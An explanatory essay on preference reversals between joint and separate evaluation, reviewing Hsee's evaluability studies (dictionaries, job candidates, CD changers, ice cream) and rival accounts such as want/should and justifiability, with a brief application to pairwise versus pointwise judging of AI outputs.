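# Joint and separate evaluation: why preferences reverse when options are compared side by side

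## What are joint and separate evaluation?

People can judge an option beside its alternatives (joint evaluation) or alone (separate evaluation), and the two settings sometimes produce opposite preferences. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) first demonstrated this in *Reversals of Preference in Allocation Decisions*. Their participants read about two neighbours disputing a vacant lot between their houses. The neighbours had to split either the proceeds of a sale or a tax bill. Each participant took the part of one homeowner and judged possible settlements, which varied in the homeowner's own payoff and in whether the neighbour got the same amount or more. One settlement gave the homeowner $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500.

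When participants saw both settlements and said which was more acceptable, 75% picked the unequal split, which paid them $100 more. When they rated the settlements one at a time on a scale, 71% rated the equal split as more acceptable. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) report these percentages in a later review, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*. Bazerman and colleagues concluded that the weight people put on the neighbour's payoff is unstable. People care a great deal about how their payoff compares with the other person's when they look at a single outcome, but care more about their own money when they choose between outcomes.

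The leading explanation of such results is based on evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. However, more than one thing changed between the two halves of the experiment, so it helps to identify those changes before explaining the results.

### Joint, separate and sequential evaluation

In joint evaluation, a person judges two or more options together and can compare them directly. In separate evaluation, a person judges one option without seeing the others. In the pure form of separate evaluation, each person sees only one option, so at least two groups of people are needed. Evaluation mode means whether people judge options jointly or separately. A joint-separate reversal occurs when people favour one option in joint evaluation and the other in separate evaluation.

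Both modes are common outside the laboratory. Hsee and colleagues point out that most car buyers compare several models before they decide, while academics mostly consider research projects one at a time. A house hunter may do both. She first compares the houses already on the market, and if she rejects them all, she then accepts or rejects each new house as it comes up. She may prefer a different kind of house in the second phase than in the first, even if her needs haven't changed.

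Her second phase isn't purely separate, however, because she remembers the houses she has already seen and will probably compare the new one with them. This is sequential evaluation, in which the same person judges the options one after another. Because of such cases, Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as ends of a continuum. The more of the other options the judge still has in mind, the closer the evaluation is to joint. One factor is how much time passes between the options. *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) gives the example of two candidates for one job. If the employer interviews them at the same time, the employer will judge them against each other, but if the interviews fall on days far enough apart, each candidate gets something close to a separate evaluation.

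People can still make comparisons in separate evaluation. A person considering a single salary offer can compare it with their expectations or their last salary. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* makes this point about reference points in general. In separate evaluation, the person doesn't see the particular alternative that the researcher, shop or employer could have put next to the option.

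The neighbour study falls between fully joint and fully separate evaluation. In it, 71% of people rated one settlement above the other, so each person must have rated both, and the "separate" ratings were really sequential. Memory of earlier settlements should pull later ratings towards the joint judgments and so hide a reversal. A large reversal appeared anyway, which is somewhat reassuring, although the earlier settlements could still have affected later ratings in some other way.

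### Mode is not the same as scale

The neighbour study also changed the question. Participants said which settlement was more acceptable when they saw both, but gave a rating when they saw only one. The kind of answer a researcher asks for, such as a choice, a rating or a price, is called the evaluation scale. Psychologists had known for two decades that preferences can change when the scale changes.

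In the classic case, from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets in which one bet had the higher probability of winning and the other had the larger prize. People chose the bet they preferred from each pair and later bid for each bet on its own. Those who had chosen the bet they were more likely to win often bid more for the one with the larger prize. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward.

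But the mode had also changed, because people chose with two bets in front of them and bid on one bet at a time. The two changes are hard to separate in practice. Choice is always a kind of joint evaluation because it requires at least two options, but people can rate or price a single item, and they usually rate or price items one at a time. So when someone compares a choice between two items with ratings of each item alone, both mode and scale have changed, and either could produce a new ranking.

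The remedy is to hold either mode or scale fixed. Nowlis and Simonson held mode fixed in a 1997 study, described by Hsee and colleagues, which showed that changing the scale alone can reverse a ranking. All their participants saw the same products together. Those who had to choose one tended to prefer cheap, lower-quality goods, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured more expensive ones, such as a $179 Panasonic.

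Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, varied both evaluation mode and response scale in experiments with gambles. Some gambles had a wide spread of outcomes and others a narrow one. People either chose a gamble to play or set minimum selling prices. On both scales, they preferred the wide-spread gambles when evaluating gambles separately and the narrow-spread gambles when evaluating them jointly. This is a little hard to reconcile with explaining the 1971 result only by how people form prices, and it suggests that part of the classic reversal may have been an effect of mode. The microwave result, however, is evidence against mode being the whole explanation.

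The kind of response people are asked for can also change how much they compare options. Schkade and Johnson (1989), in *Cognitive Processes in Preference Reversals*, used computers to trace how people searched for information as they chose, priced or rated. People took much less time over choices and often compared the alternatives directly. When they gave prices or ratings, they were more inclined to consider the alternatives one after the other. Asking people to choose between two options shown side by side therefore more or less forces them to compare the two, but asking them to price each one may not.

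### What counts as a reversal

Hsee ran a study that kept the scale constant. He asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors in a used-book shop, looking for a music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. He randomly gave each student one of three questionnaires, describing either both dictionaries, only the like-new one, or only the one with the torn cover. All the students answered the same question about how much they would pay. The average answers, to the nearest dollar, were:

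| Evaluation mode | Torn cover, 20,000 entries | Like new, 10,000 entries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | $27 | $19 | +$8 |
| Separate | $20 | $24 | −$4 |

A preference reverses when the difference in value between two options changes sign. People valued the torn dictionary at $8 more than the other when they saw both side by side, but at $4 less when they saw only one. When results are percentages, a preference reverses if the majority switches sides. In the neighbour study, the share favouring the unequal split went from 75% to at most 29%. A fall to 55% would have weakened the preference without reversing it.

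To test the result, Hsee compared the two differences with each other. Write M for a mean price, s² for a variance and n for a number of participants. Let J stand for the joint condition and S for the separate ones, and let A and B be the two options. His statistic is

t = [(M_JA − M_JB) − (M_SA − M_SB)] / √(s²_J/n_J + s²_SA/n_SA + s²_SB/n_SB)

The numerator is the gap between the options in joint evaluation minus the gap in separate evaluation. For the dictionaries, its absolute value is $12. The denominator estimates how much this difference would vary by chance. It has one term for the joint group, because each person priced both dictionaries, and two for the separate groups, because different people priced each one. The t value for the dictionaries was 4.56, far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

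A large t from this formula shows that the two gaps differ, but not necessarily that the preference reversed. If the separate groups had offered $22 for the torn dictionary and $20 for the like-new one, the gap would have shrunk from $8 to $2. With enough participants, t would still have been large, even though people valued the torn dictionary more in both modes. Establishing a reversal therefore also requires testing the preference within each mode. For the dictionaries, the joint preference was very clear (t = 7.11), but the separate preference for the like-new copy was not significant at the usual .05 level (t = 1.69, p = .1). In another of Hsee's studies, on salaries for two job candidates, the separate preference was strong but the joint one was uncertain (t = 1.65). The averages did reverse in both studies, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss them, but the evidence is most convincing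 when each preference holds up by itself and the two point in opposite directions.

A reversal requires a change of sign because a difference that only shrinks has too many possible causes, some of them uninteresting. People who see one option may fail to notice an attribute (a feature on which the options differ), or may not know how to judge it and give a middling answer, and a noisy measure can miss a real preference. A shrinking difference is also less troubling, since the same option still wins or, at worst, the two tie. Hsee also distinguishes reversals from effects that show up when each person sees both options and vanish when different people see each one, and he cites work by Fox and Tversky from 1995. They found that people prefer gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds when they compare the two, but show no preference either way when they evaluate each gamble alone.

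Evaluation mode can also make all the options more attractive, or all of them less attractive. This isn't a reversal, because their order stays the same. In six experiments by Hsee and Leclerc, summarised by Chicago Booth, products that were better than a natural reference point looked more attractive when people saw them separately, and products that were worse looked more attractive when people saw them jointly.

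The dictionary study used separate groups so that people pricing one dictionary couldn't compare it with the other. If one person priced the torn dictionary and then the like-new one, the second price would partly reflect a comparison, and the researcher would be measuring sequential evaluation instead. The drawback is that no individual in the separate groups ranks the two options. The data show that one random group valued the like-new copy more highly than another random group valued the torn copy, but not that any particular person changed their mind. This problem is worse with ratings than with prices, because people who have seen only one dictionary may not mean the same thing by a 7 out of 10 as people who have seen only the other. A dollar is the same for everyone, although people differ on what counts as a lot of money for a dictionary.

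### Pairwise comparison, pointwise scoring and framing

People who assess the outputs of AI systems face the same choice of formats. In pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs, such as two answers to the same question, and says which is better. In pointwise scoring, a judge scores one output at a time, perhaps from 1 to 10. The judge may be a human or a language model, called an AI judge. Developers use these judgments to rank systems and to train reward models, which learn to score outputs and whose scores are used to train other models.

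In pairwise comparison, judges evaluate outputs jointly and choose between them. In pointwise scoring, they rate each output separately, or sequentially if one rater works through a batch and remembers the earlier items. Switching formats therefore changes both the evaluation mode and the response scale, as the neighbour study did. To isolate the effect of mode, an experimenter could ask judges to score each of two outputs shown side by side, and compare those scores with the ones the same outputs receive when judges see them alone.

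A framing effect, by contrast, is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts in different words. A surgeon can tell patients that 90 out of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 out of 100 die. Framing has an effect if patients told about survival are more willing to have the operation than patients told about deaths. A patient who hears only one description is like someone evaluating an option separately, and a patient who hears both can compare them. But both descriptions refer to the same operation, so anyone who recognises this has no reason to want it more under one of them, whereas the two dictionaries were different objects and a sensible person could prefer either.

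## Why can a second option reverse the ranking?

A second option gives people something to compare the first with. In Hsee's dictionary study, students who saw only the torn copy could tell that a torn cover was a defect, but most of them presumably had no idea whether 20,000 entries was a lot for a music dictionary. Students who saw both dictionaries could tell that the torn one had twice as many entries as the other. Hsee's explanation of joint-separate reversals, the evaluability hypothesis, starts from this difference.

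The hypothesis concerns pairs of options that involve a trade-off. Hsee and colleagues call the option that people favour in joint evaluation J and the one they favour in separate evaluation S. The explanation has five steps:

1. J is better on one attribute, and S is better on another.
2. J's strong attribute is hard to evaluate. People know which direction is better, but they can't tell whether a particular value is good. S's strong attribute is easy to evaluate.
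3. In separate evaluation, people who see different values of the hard attribute react to them in much the same way. The easy attribute therefore decides most of the difference between the options, and S comes out ahead.
4. In joint evaluation, people compare the two values of the hard attribute directly, so it counts for more. The easy attribute gains little, because people could already judge it.
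5. If the hard attribute matters enough, or J's lead on it is large enough, J overtakes S.

On this account, preferences should reverse in only one direction, with the option that is better on the hard-to-evaluate attribute winning in joint evaluation and losing in separate evaluation. The dispute between neighbours fits this pattern, because a homeowner who gets $600 for a vacant lot has no obvious way to tell whether that is a good settlement but can see at once that the neighbour is getting more. However, Hsee already knew the neighbour and dictionary results when he applied the hypothesis to them, and he described those explanations as post hoc. The experiments he designed to test the hypothesis provide better evidence.

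### How people judge a single value

Whether an attribute is hard to evaluate depends on what the judge knows. A business school admissions officer can judge a score on the GMAT, the usual entrance test, at a glance, while most other people can't. An attribute can be hard to evaluate even when its value is exact and familiar. A traveller knows how much $50 is, but she can't tell whether $50 a night is cheap in a country whose hotel prices she has never seen. Attributes with only two possible values, such as whether a vase is broken or whole, tend to be easy because anyone who sees one value knows the alternative.

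Hsee and colleagues describe three states of knowledge about an attribute and the curve each should produce in a plot of people's evaluations against its value. Suppose two business-school applicants differ only in their GMAT scores, 610 and 590, and different people evaluate each one.

If the evaluators know only that higher scores are better, the curve should be roughly flat. Someone who sees only a 590 or only a 610 can't tell whether it is good, so both scores will get middling evaluations on average, although individual answers may vary a lot. In practice the curve will slope a little, because people draw on what they know of other tests and assume, for example, that a score of zero is bad.

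If the evaluators know the average, the curve should look like a step, with scores above the average counting as good and scores below it as bad. An average of 500 would make both applicants look good, with little difference between them, while an average of 600 would make one look good and the other bad. The real curve is probably closer to an S-shape, since evaluators will guess that 601 is barely better than 600.

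If the evaluators know the worst and best possible scores, the curve should rise all the way from one to the other, and any two scores should get different evaluations. The curve should be steeper when the range is narrower. A difference of 20 points is a fifth of the range from 550 to 650 but only a twentieth of the range from 400 to 800, so the two applicants should look further apart in the narrower range. Beattie and Baron found in 1991 that changing the range affected only judgments of unfamiliar things, which makes sense if people who know an attribute well don't need to be told its range.

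To test these predictions, Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to play the part of a university admissions officer. Each student rated one foreign applicant, Jane, for her potential to succeed in college, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). Jane had taken an "Academic Potential Exam" in her own country. All the students read that the exam was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better. The researchers then varied Jane's score and the reference information, which made twelve versions of the questionnaire. The average ratings were:

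| What students knew about other scores | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average was 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst was 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without reference information, an extra 300 points raised Jane's rating by only 0.71, and the ratings for the four scores did not differ significantly from one another. Students who knew the average distinguished scores below it from scores above it, but not 1,100 from 1,200 or 1,300 from 1,400. Students who knew the range gave significantly different ratings to all four scores, and their ratings of the lowest and highest scores differed by 5.26. The biggest jump was still between 1,200 and 1,300, so these students may have treated the midpoint of the range as an average.

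Part of the result in the bottom row was almost guaranteed, since a student who read that the worst score was 1,100 and that Jane had scored 1,100 could hardly rate her highly. More interestingly, one sentence about other scores was enough to make these students respond to Jane's, even though none of them saw a second applicant. This suggests that people need something to judge a value against, and that a rival option is only one way to provide it.

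### Two attributes that pull in opposite directions

Jane had only one attribute that varied, so her ratings couldn't show a trade-off, but Hsee's hiring study varied two. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and wanted to hire a programmer, for $20,000 to $40,000 a year, who could use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade point average of 3.0. The other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. The students knew what both averages meant because their university graded on a five-point scale, but they had little idea how many KY programs a good programmer would have written.

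Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $33,200 and the one with better grades $31,200. Students who saw only one candidate offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700. Comparison thus raised the experienced candidate's offer by $6,400 and lowered the other's by $1,500. Students who saw only the experienced candidate could tell that the grades were poor, but didn't know how much value to give the experience.

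Hsee also checked his assumption about which attribute was hard to evaluate. After students in the separate groups named a salary, they rated how clear an idea they had of the quality of the candidate's grades and of the candidate's experience with KY. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), the average rating was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. Without a check like this, the explanation can become circular, because a researcher could label whichever attribute lost influence in separate evaluation as hard to evaluate. In most studies of joint-separate reversals, researchers have assumed which attribute was hard to evaluate.

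In the hiring study, the averages reversed even though both attributes, grades and KY programs, were numbers, but the preference for the experienced candidate in joint evaluation was statistically uncertain. This suggests that reversals don't depend on the contrast in the dictionary and neighbour studies, where the easy attribute had only two values (torn or not, equal or unequal) and the hard one was a number.

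Some cases fit this explanation less well. In a 1994 study, Bazerman and a different group of colleagues gave MBA students hypothetical job offers. One firm offered a higher salary but paid similar people even more, while another offered a lower salary and paid similar people the same. The students rated the higher salary as more acceptable in joint evaluation and the lower one as more acceptable in separate evaluation. MBA students surely have some idea of what a good salary is. Hsee and colleagues concede this and suggest that comparison made the salaries even easier to evaluate. That may be true, but comparison probably makes almost any attribute a little easier to judge, so their reply would be more convincing with a measurement to support it.

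### When does the ranking flip?

A little algebra gives the condition for a reversal. Let Dx be J's lead on the hard attribute and wx the weight of that attribute, meaning how much each unit of the lead is worth to people who can judge it. Let Dy be S's lead on the easy attribute and wy the weight of that attribute. Let e be the evaluability of the hard attribute in separate evaluation, which is 0 if people don't respond to the attribute and 1 if they respond as fully as they would in joint evaluation.

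J's overall lead is wx·Dx − wy·Dy in joint evaluation and e·wx·Dx − wy·Dy in separate evaluation. A reversal needs the joint lead to be positive and the separate lead to be negative, which means that

e·wx·Dx < wy·Dy < wx·Dx

Suppose employers value each extra KY program at $100 of salary and each extra grade point at $2,000 (these weights are invented). One programmer has written 60 more programs, a lead worth $6,000, and the other has a grade point average 1.9 points higher, a lead worth $3,800. In joint evaluation, the experienced candidate therefore gets $2,200 more. If e is 0.25, the lead in experience is worth only $1,500 in separate evaluation, and the experienced candidate gets $2,300 less. The preference reverses because the value of the lead in grades falls between the two values of the lead in experience.

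With these weights, the reversal disappears once e passes 3,800/6,000, or about 0.63. At e = 0.75, the experienced candidate leads by $700 in separate evaluation and $2,200 in joint evaluation. So the two modes can agree even when people judge the hard attribute imperfectly. If the lead in grades were worth more than $6,000, the candidate with better grades would win in both modes, whatever the value of e.

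The ranking reverses only if the two attributes differ in evaluability. Suppose both are equally hard to evaluate, so that people count each lead at the same fraction e of its full worth. J's lead in separate evaluation is then e(wx·Dx − wy·Dy). This is smaller than J's lead in joint evaluation but has the same sign unless e is 0, so the preference weakens without reversing.

This simplified model assumes that people add up the attributes and that seeing both options makes the hard attribute fully evaluable. In fact, a comparison shows how many more programs one candidate has written, but an employer may still not know how much the extra 60 matter.

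The value of e can't be calculated from the real hiring results either. The experienced candidate led by $2,000 in joint evaluation and trailed by $5,900 in separate evaluation, which gives two equations for three unknowns, e and the worth of each lead. If e was 0, the lead in experience was worth $7,900 and the lead in grades $5,900. If e was 0.25, they were worth about $10,500 and $8,500. Both versions fit the data exactly. To test the hypothesis, a researcher therefore has to change e and see whether the ranking changes with it.

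### Turning the reversal on and off

Hsee did this in two experiments. In one, 98 University of Chicago students priced one or both of two televisions. One scored 90 for "clarity" and 9 for "warranty", and the other scored 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher numbers were better, so both attributes were hard to evaluate. They offered more for the television with the clearer picture in both joint and separate evaluation, although the difference in separate evaluation wasn't significant. When both attributes are hard to evaluate, the algebra implies a preference in the same direction in both modes, but a weaker one in separate evaluation.

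Hsee then told the same students that the warranty score was the length of the warranty in months. On average, students who saw both televisions still offered more for the clearer picture, but those who saw only one offered more for the longer warranty. The difference between joint and separate evaluation was significant (t = 3.47), but the preference for the longer warranty in separate evaluation was weak (p = .12). Every student gave prices both before and after learning what the score meant, so their first answers may have partly influenced their second.

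The other experiment avoided this problem by giving each version of the questionnaire to different students. It involved 202 students and two CD changers, which are players that hold several discs. The students read that total harmonic distortion is a measure of sound quality and that lower is better. One machine had distortion of .003% and held 5 CDs, and the other had distortion of .01% and held 20. Most students could tell that 20 was a lot of CDs but not whether .01% was a lot of distortion. Half the versions of the questionnaire therefore added that distortion in most CD changers on the market runs from .002% at best to .012% at worst. The average prices that students were willing to pay were:

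| Information about distortion | Evaluation mode | .003% distortion, 5 CDs | .01% distortion, 20 CDs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No range | Joint | $228 | $204 | +$24 |
| No range | Separate | $212 | $256 | −$44 |
| Range given | Joint | $222 | $186 | +$36 |
| Range given | Separate | $222 | $177 | +$45 |

When students weren't given the range, the preference reversed between the two modes. Those who saw both machines offered $24 more for the one with better sound, which just missed significance (p = .06), while those who saw only one offered $44 more for the one that held more discs (p < .01). Giving students the range switched the separate preference to the machine with better sound, so students offered significantly more for that machine in both modes and the reversal disappeared.

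Most of this switch came from the students who saw only the 20-disc machine. They offered $256 without the range and $177 with it, presumably because the range showed them that .01% was close to the worst on the market. Learning that .003% was close to the best raised offers for the 5-disc machine by only $10. The evaluability hypothesis doesn't explain why the first effect was so much larger, but only about 34 students received each version of the questionnaire, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

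The range made distortion easier to judge, but still not as easy as capacity. Students rated how clear an idea they had of each on a four-point scale, and distortion rose from 1.98 to 2.53 while capacity stayed at about 3.2. The reversal still vanished, as it should once evaluability passes the threshold. I give this study more weight than the television one because both separate preferences held up.

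Reference information shouldn't remove every kind of reversal. When Nowlis and Simonson told some participants that microwave ovens cost between $99 and $299, the gap between choices and ratings was as large as before. That gap came from the response scale rather than a difference in evaluation mode, so knowing the price range shouldn't have reduced it. Hsee and colleagues add that most people already know roughly what a microwave costs, and that a $200 range may make the $40 difference between the two ovens look small.

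### When less looks better

In the studies so far, each option had a real advantage. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) found reversals even when one option was better in the only respect that should have mattered. He asked 69 students to imagine wanting ice cream on a beach by Lake Michigan. One vendor put 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup, and another put 7 oz of the same brand in a 5 oz cup. The students saw a drawing of one or both servings, with the amounts marked, and named the most they would pay.

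Two more experiments had the same structure. In one, 98 students saw life-size drawings of ice cream without any measurements. The larger serving exactly filled its cup, and the smaller one rose above the rim. In the other, 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all intact. The larger set had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had 31 intact pieces out of 40. The average prices were:

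| Experiment | Option | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream with amounts | 8 oz in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| | 7 oz in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Ice cream, drawings only | Larger serving, cup exactly full | $1.80 | $2.02 |
| | Smaller serving, cup overfilled | $2.23 | $1.81 |
| Dinnerware | 31 intact pieces, 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| | 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

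In each experiment, students offered more for the better option when they saw both and more for the worse option when they saw only one. All six differences were significant, whereas the hiring and dictionary studies each had one weak difference. In separate evaluation, adding seven good pieces and nine broken ones to a set of dinnerware lowered the price students offered by more than $9.

According to Hsee, people who see only one option judge its value against whatever reference is at hand. A buyer cares about the amount of ice cream, but few people know whether 7 oz is a generous serving. Anyone can see whether the ice cream overflows its cup or falls short, so the cup becomes the reference. For the dinnerware, the reference is the total number of pieces, and a set with broken pieces falls short of it. People who see both options can compare them with each other, so the cup no longer matters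 much.

The experiments also show that only one option has to differ from its reference. In the drawings without measurements, the larger serving exactly filled its cup, and overfilling the smaller cup was enough to produce the effect. In the dinnerware experiment, the smaller set was complete and only the larger one was flawed.

In a fourth experiment, Hsee asked 83 students to imagine that a friend had given them either a $55 wool coat, from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500, or a $45 wool scarf, from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50. Students who imagined getting the scarf rated their friend as more generous, at 5.63 against 5.00 on a scale from 0 to 6. Hsee anticipated the objection that a scarf might be more useful than a coat, and replied that generosity should depend on what the gift cost. Still, a recipient might reasonably think it less generous of a friend to pick nearly the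 cheapest coat in the shop. The experiment also had no joint condition, so it shows that a cheaper gift can seem more generous, but not that the ranking reverses when people compare the two gifts.

None of these students knowingly preferred less to more. Hsee points out that only the experimenter could see that the 7 oz serving was the smaller one. He expected the effect to be weaker among ice cream sellers, who would know what 7 oz is worth, and when both servings overflowed their cups. The first expectation follows directly from the evaluability hypothesis. But he inferred that the students found the amounts hard to judge without asking them, although he had asked participants in the hiring study.

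### Problems from different categories

Students seem to have judged the coat against other coats and the scarf against other scarves. Something similar happens with public problems. Kahneman and Ritov (1994) showed people headlines and asked how much they would contribute towards a solution. One headline was about skin cancer among farm workers, and another about hunters nearly wiping out several species of Australian mammals. In joint evaluation people offered more for the farm workers, but in separate evaluation they offered more for the mammals.

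Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade later found the same pattern with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing in coral reefs around Asia. People who saw both problems considered the disease more important and expected more satisfaction from contributing to it. The reefs were rated higher on both measures when people saw one problem at a time.

These problems share no obvious attribute such as distortion or grades. To explain the results, Hsee and colleagues combine evaluability with norm theory, which Kahneman and Miller proposed in 1986. According to norm theory, people who evaluate a single thing think of what is normal for its category and use that as the standard. Myeloma seems fairly minor to someone who reads only about it and thinks of other human health problems, while cyanide fishing seems serious to someone who reads only about it and thinks of other ecological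 problems. People can easily judge how important each problem is within its category, but its overall importance is hard to judge without a comparison. When they see the two together, they recognise that only one threatens human health, and most give priority to health.

People judge each option here against its category, as they judged the ice cream against its cup. In separate evaluation, a strong member of a less important category can therefore beat a weak member of a more important one. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on knowing in advance which category people will think of. For example, someone could classify cyanide fishing as a threat to the food supply and judge it very differently.

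A related study by Irwin and colleagues is harder to interpret. People who had to choose between better air quality in Denver and a video recorder overwhelmingly chose the air quality. When the researchers presented the two improvements separately, most people were willing to pay more for the recorder. But the response scale changed along with the evaluation mode, because people made a choice in one condition and stated a price in the other. Hsee and colleagues also suggest that people may have felt selfish choosing a small benefit for themselves over cleaner air for a whole city, a motive unrelated to evaluability.

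Low evaluability can affect judgments even when preferences don't reverse. In 1992, Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from dying in uncovered oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. These averages are nearly flat, like the top row of the score study, and the likely reason is the same: people had no idea what counts as a large number of bird deaths. If so, people who see several quantities should be more sensitive to the differences between them. Frederick and Fischhoff found much greater sensitivity when the same people valued goods of different sizes than when different people valued each one.

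Proportions are easier to judge than totals, because everyone knows that they run from 0% to 100%. Hsee and colleagues imagine one programme that would save 20% of 50,000 endangered birds and another that would save 80% of 5,000. The first would save more birds (10,000 against 4,000), but the researchers expect people to favour the second in separate evaluation, because 80% sounds like a lot. Baron found in 1997 that people's tendency to respond to relative rather than absolute risk was strongest when different people judged each case, and weaker in joint evaluation. Researchers on charitable giving have called this sort of mistake the evaluability bias, which *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* defines as weighting an attribute by how easy it is to evaluate instead of by criteria that people would consider more relevant on reflection.

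### General evaluability theory

The bird study raises the broader question of when people respond at all to differences in something they care about. Hsee and Zhang (2010) call this responsiveness value sensitivity, and they extended the earlier hypothesis to explain it in *General Evaluability Theory*. Lu and Hsee (2018) summarise the theory in *Joint evaluation versus single evaluation*. In their summary, evaluability depends on three factors together: evaluation mode, the judge's knowledge of the attribute, and whether the attribute is inherently easy to evaluate or people have to learn how to judge it.

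Hsee's early experiments varied mode, meaning whether people saw the options together or separately, and knowledge of the attribute. A person can learn that .01% is a lot of distortion by seeing a machine with .003%, or by reading what is normal on the market. The third factor is whether people have an innate scale for the attribute, as they do for temperature. A person in a freezing room feels cold without seeing a second room or knowing the average temperature of rooms. People have no innate scale for the size of a diamond. A jeweller has learned to judge it, but most other people need another diamond for comparison.

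The factors can partly substitute for one another. A second option should make the most difference when the judge knows little about an attribute and has no innate scale for it. It should matter much less to a jeweller judging diamonds, or to anyone judging whether a room is too cold. In the reversal inequality, knowledge and an innate scale both raise e, which narrows the gap between separate and joint evaluation.

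Hsee and Zhang also use the theory to explain why people mispredict how much a difference will matter to them or to others. Someone choosing between two salaries sees both numbers and can easily imagine being happier with the larger one. Once in the job, they live with one salary and may hardly notice the difference. The theory also covers duration neglect, people's tendency to give little weight to how long an experience lasted when they look back on it. Lu and Hsee add differences between joint and separate evaluation in attitudes to risk and to waiting. A result that fits the theory in one of these areas is weak evidence that it is right in another.

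*Interattribute evaluation theory* (2019) revises the account of how people judge an attribute without reference information. It proposes that they first look for a reference value on the same attribute, such as an average or another option's value. If they find none, they may compare the attribute with another attribute of the same option. They are more likely to do this when the two values are compatible, such as the ounces of ice cream in a serving and the ounces its cup can hold. People who see one unfamiliar value may therefore judge it confidently against the wrong attribute instead of giving it a middling judgment.

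## What explains the reversals that evaluability does not?

Preferences sometimes reverse even when people can already judge both attributes, as the MBA students who considered job offers presumably could. Evaluability also doesn't explain why seeing two products together can make both look worse. Psychologists have proposed several other mechanisms for such cases. Some argue that many joint-separate reversals aren't inconsistencies, because a second option gives people new information.

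### What people want and what they think they should want

Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni proposed in 1998 that people respond to some attributes because they want to and to others because they think they should. According to their want/should proposition, "should" attributes count for more in joint evaluation and "want" attributes in separate evaluation.

In the dispute between neighbours, they treated equality as the want attribute and the homeowner's own payoff as the should attribute, although many people would call fairness the duty and money the temptation. The labels make sense because a homeowner will probably feel immediate resentment if she hears that her neighbour is getting $200 more than she is, but she would advise a friend to take the larger payment. According to Hsee and colleagues, separate evaluation gives people more leeway to follow their inclinations. If she sees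 only the $600 offer, she can reject it out of resentment without thinking about the money she would lose. If she also sees an equal split of $500 each, it is clear that choosing equality would cost her $100.

Many results fit both this account and evaluability. In 1993, Hsee asked people about two four-year salaries, one that was higher overall but fell each year and one that was lower but rose. People slightly preferred the higher salary in joint evaluation but favoured the rising one in separate evaluation. The rise could be the want attribute because it feels good, but people can also tell that it is good without seeing another offer, as evaluability requires.

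Learning the usual range of settlements would make the homeowner's payoff easier to judge, so the evaluability hypothesis predicts a weaker reversal. The want/should proposition predicts that the reversal will persist, because knowing the range wouldn't lessen her resentment of the neighbour's larger share.

Hsee and colleagues found the proposition appealing for conflicts between money and fairness but raised two objections to it as a general explanation. One is that researchers often can't say in advance which attribute people want and which they feel they should consider. It isn't clear whether an employer wants good grades and feels obliged to consider programming experience, or the other way round. The same problem arises in a 1993 study by Lowenthal, who invented a race between two candidates for Congress. One would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction, and the other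 would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. People voted for the first when they compared the two, but rated the second more highly in separate evaluation. A voter could want a clean record in a politician or feel she ought to insist on one.

Their other objection is that the proposition doesn't explain why information about the range of distortion removed the reversal for CD changers. This is a good argument against want/should as the only cause of reversals. It is weaker for the reversals involving neighbours and job offers, because choosing a CD changer involves no conflict between money and fairness. Hsee and colleagues left open whether those reversals came from wants and shoulds, from evaluability or from both.

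### Attributes that people think they shouldn't use

Li and Hsee (2019), in *Beyond preference reversal*, point out that when two options differ on two attributes, a reversal doesn't show which attribute's influence changed. The attribute that favours J may have gained influence in joint evaluation, the attribute that favours S may have lost it, or both may have happened. They therefore studied options that differed on only one attribute.

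Li and Hsee distinguish an attribute's evaluability from its justifiability, meaning whether people believe they should base their decision on it. The number of programs a job candidate has written is a justifiable basis for a decision but hard to evaluate, so it should have a larger effect in joint evaluation. People can easily recognise whether the candidate belongs to a minority group that faces discrimination, but they find it hard to justify basing their decision on that. Li and Hsee therefore predicted that group membership would have a larger effect in separate evaluation.

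The evaluability hypothesis alone doesn't predict that comparing candidates will reduce the effect of their group on an employer's decisions. An employer can recognise a candidate's group with or without a rival present, so comparison should leave that effect roughly unchanged. On Li and Hsee's account, comparison should reduce it. A likely reason is that an employer who offers two equally qualified people different salaries can see that she is discriminating, but with only one candidate she has no second salary to compare.

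Li and Hsee ran four experiments and found support for both predictions. In one, they varied evaluability and justifiability independently, which is important because the two often go together. Another took place in a naturally occurring setting. This helps because participants in a laboratory study of prejudice may guess its purpose when they see two candidates who differ only in their group, and then hide their bias.

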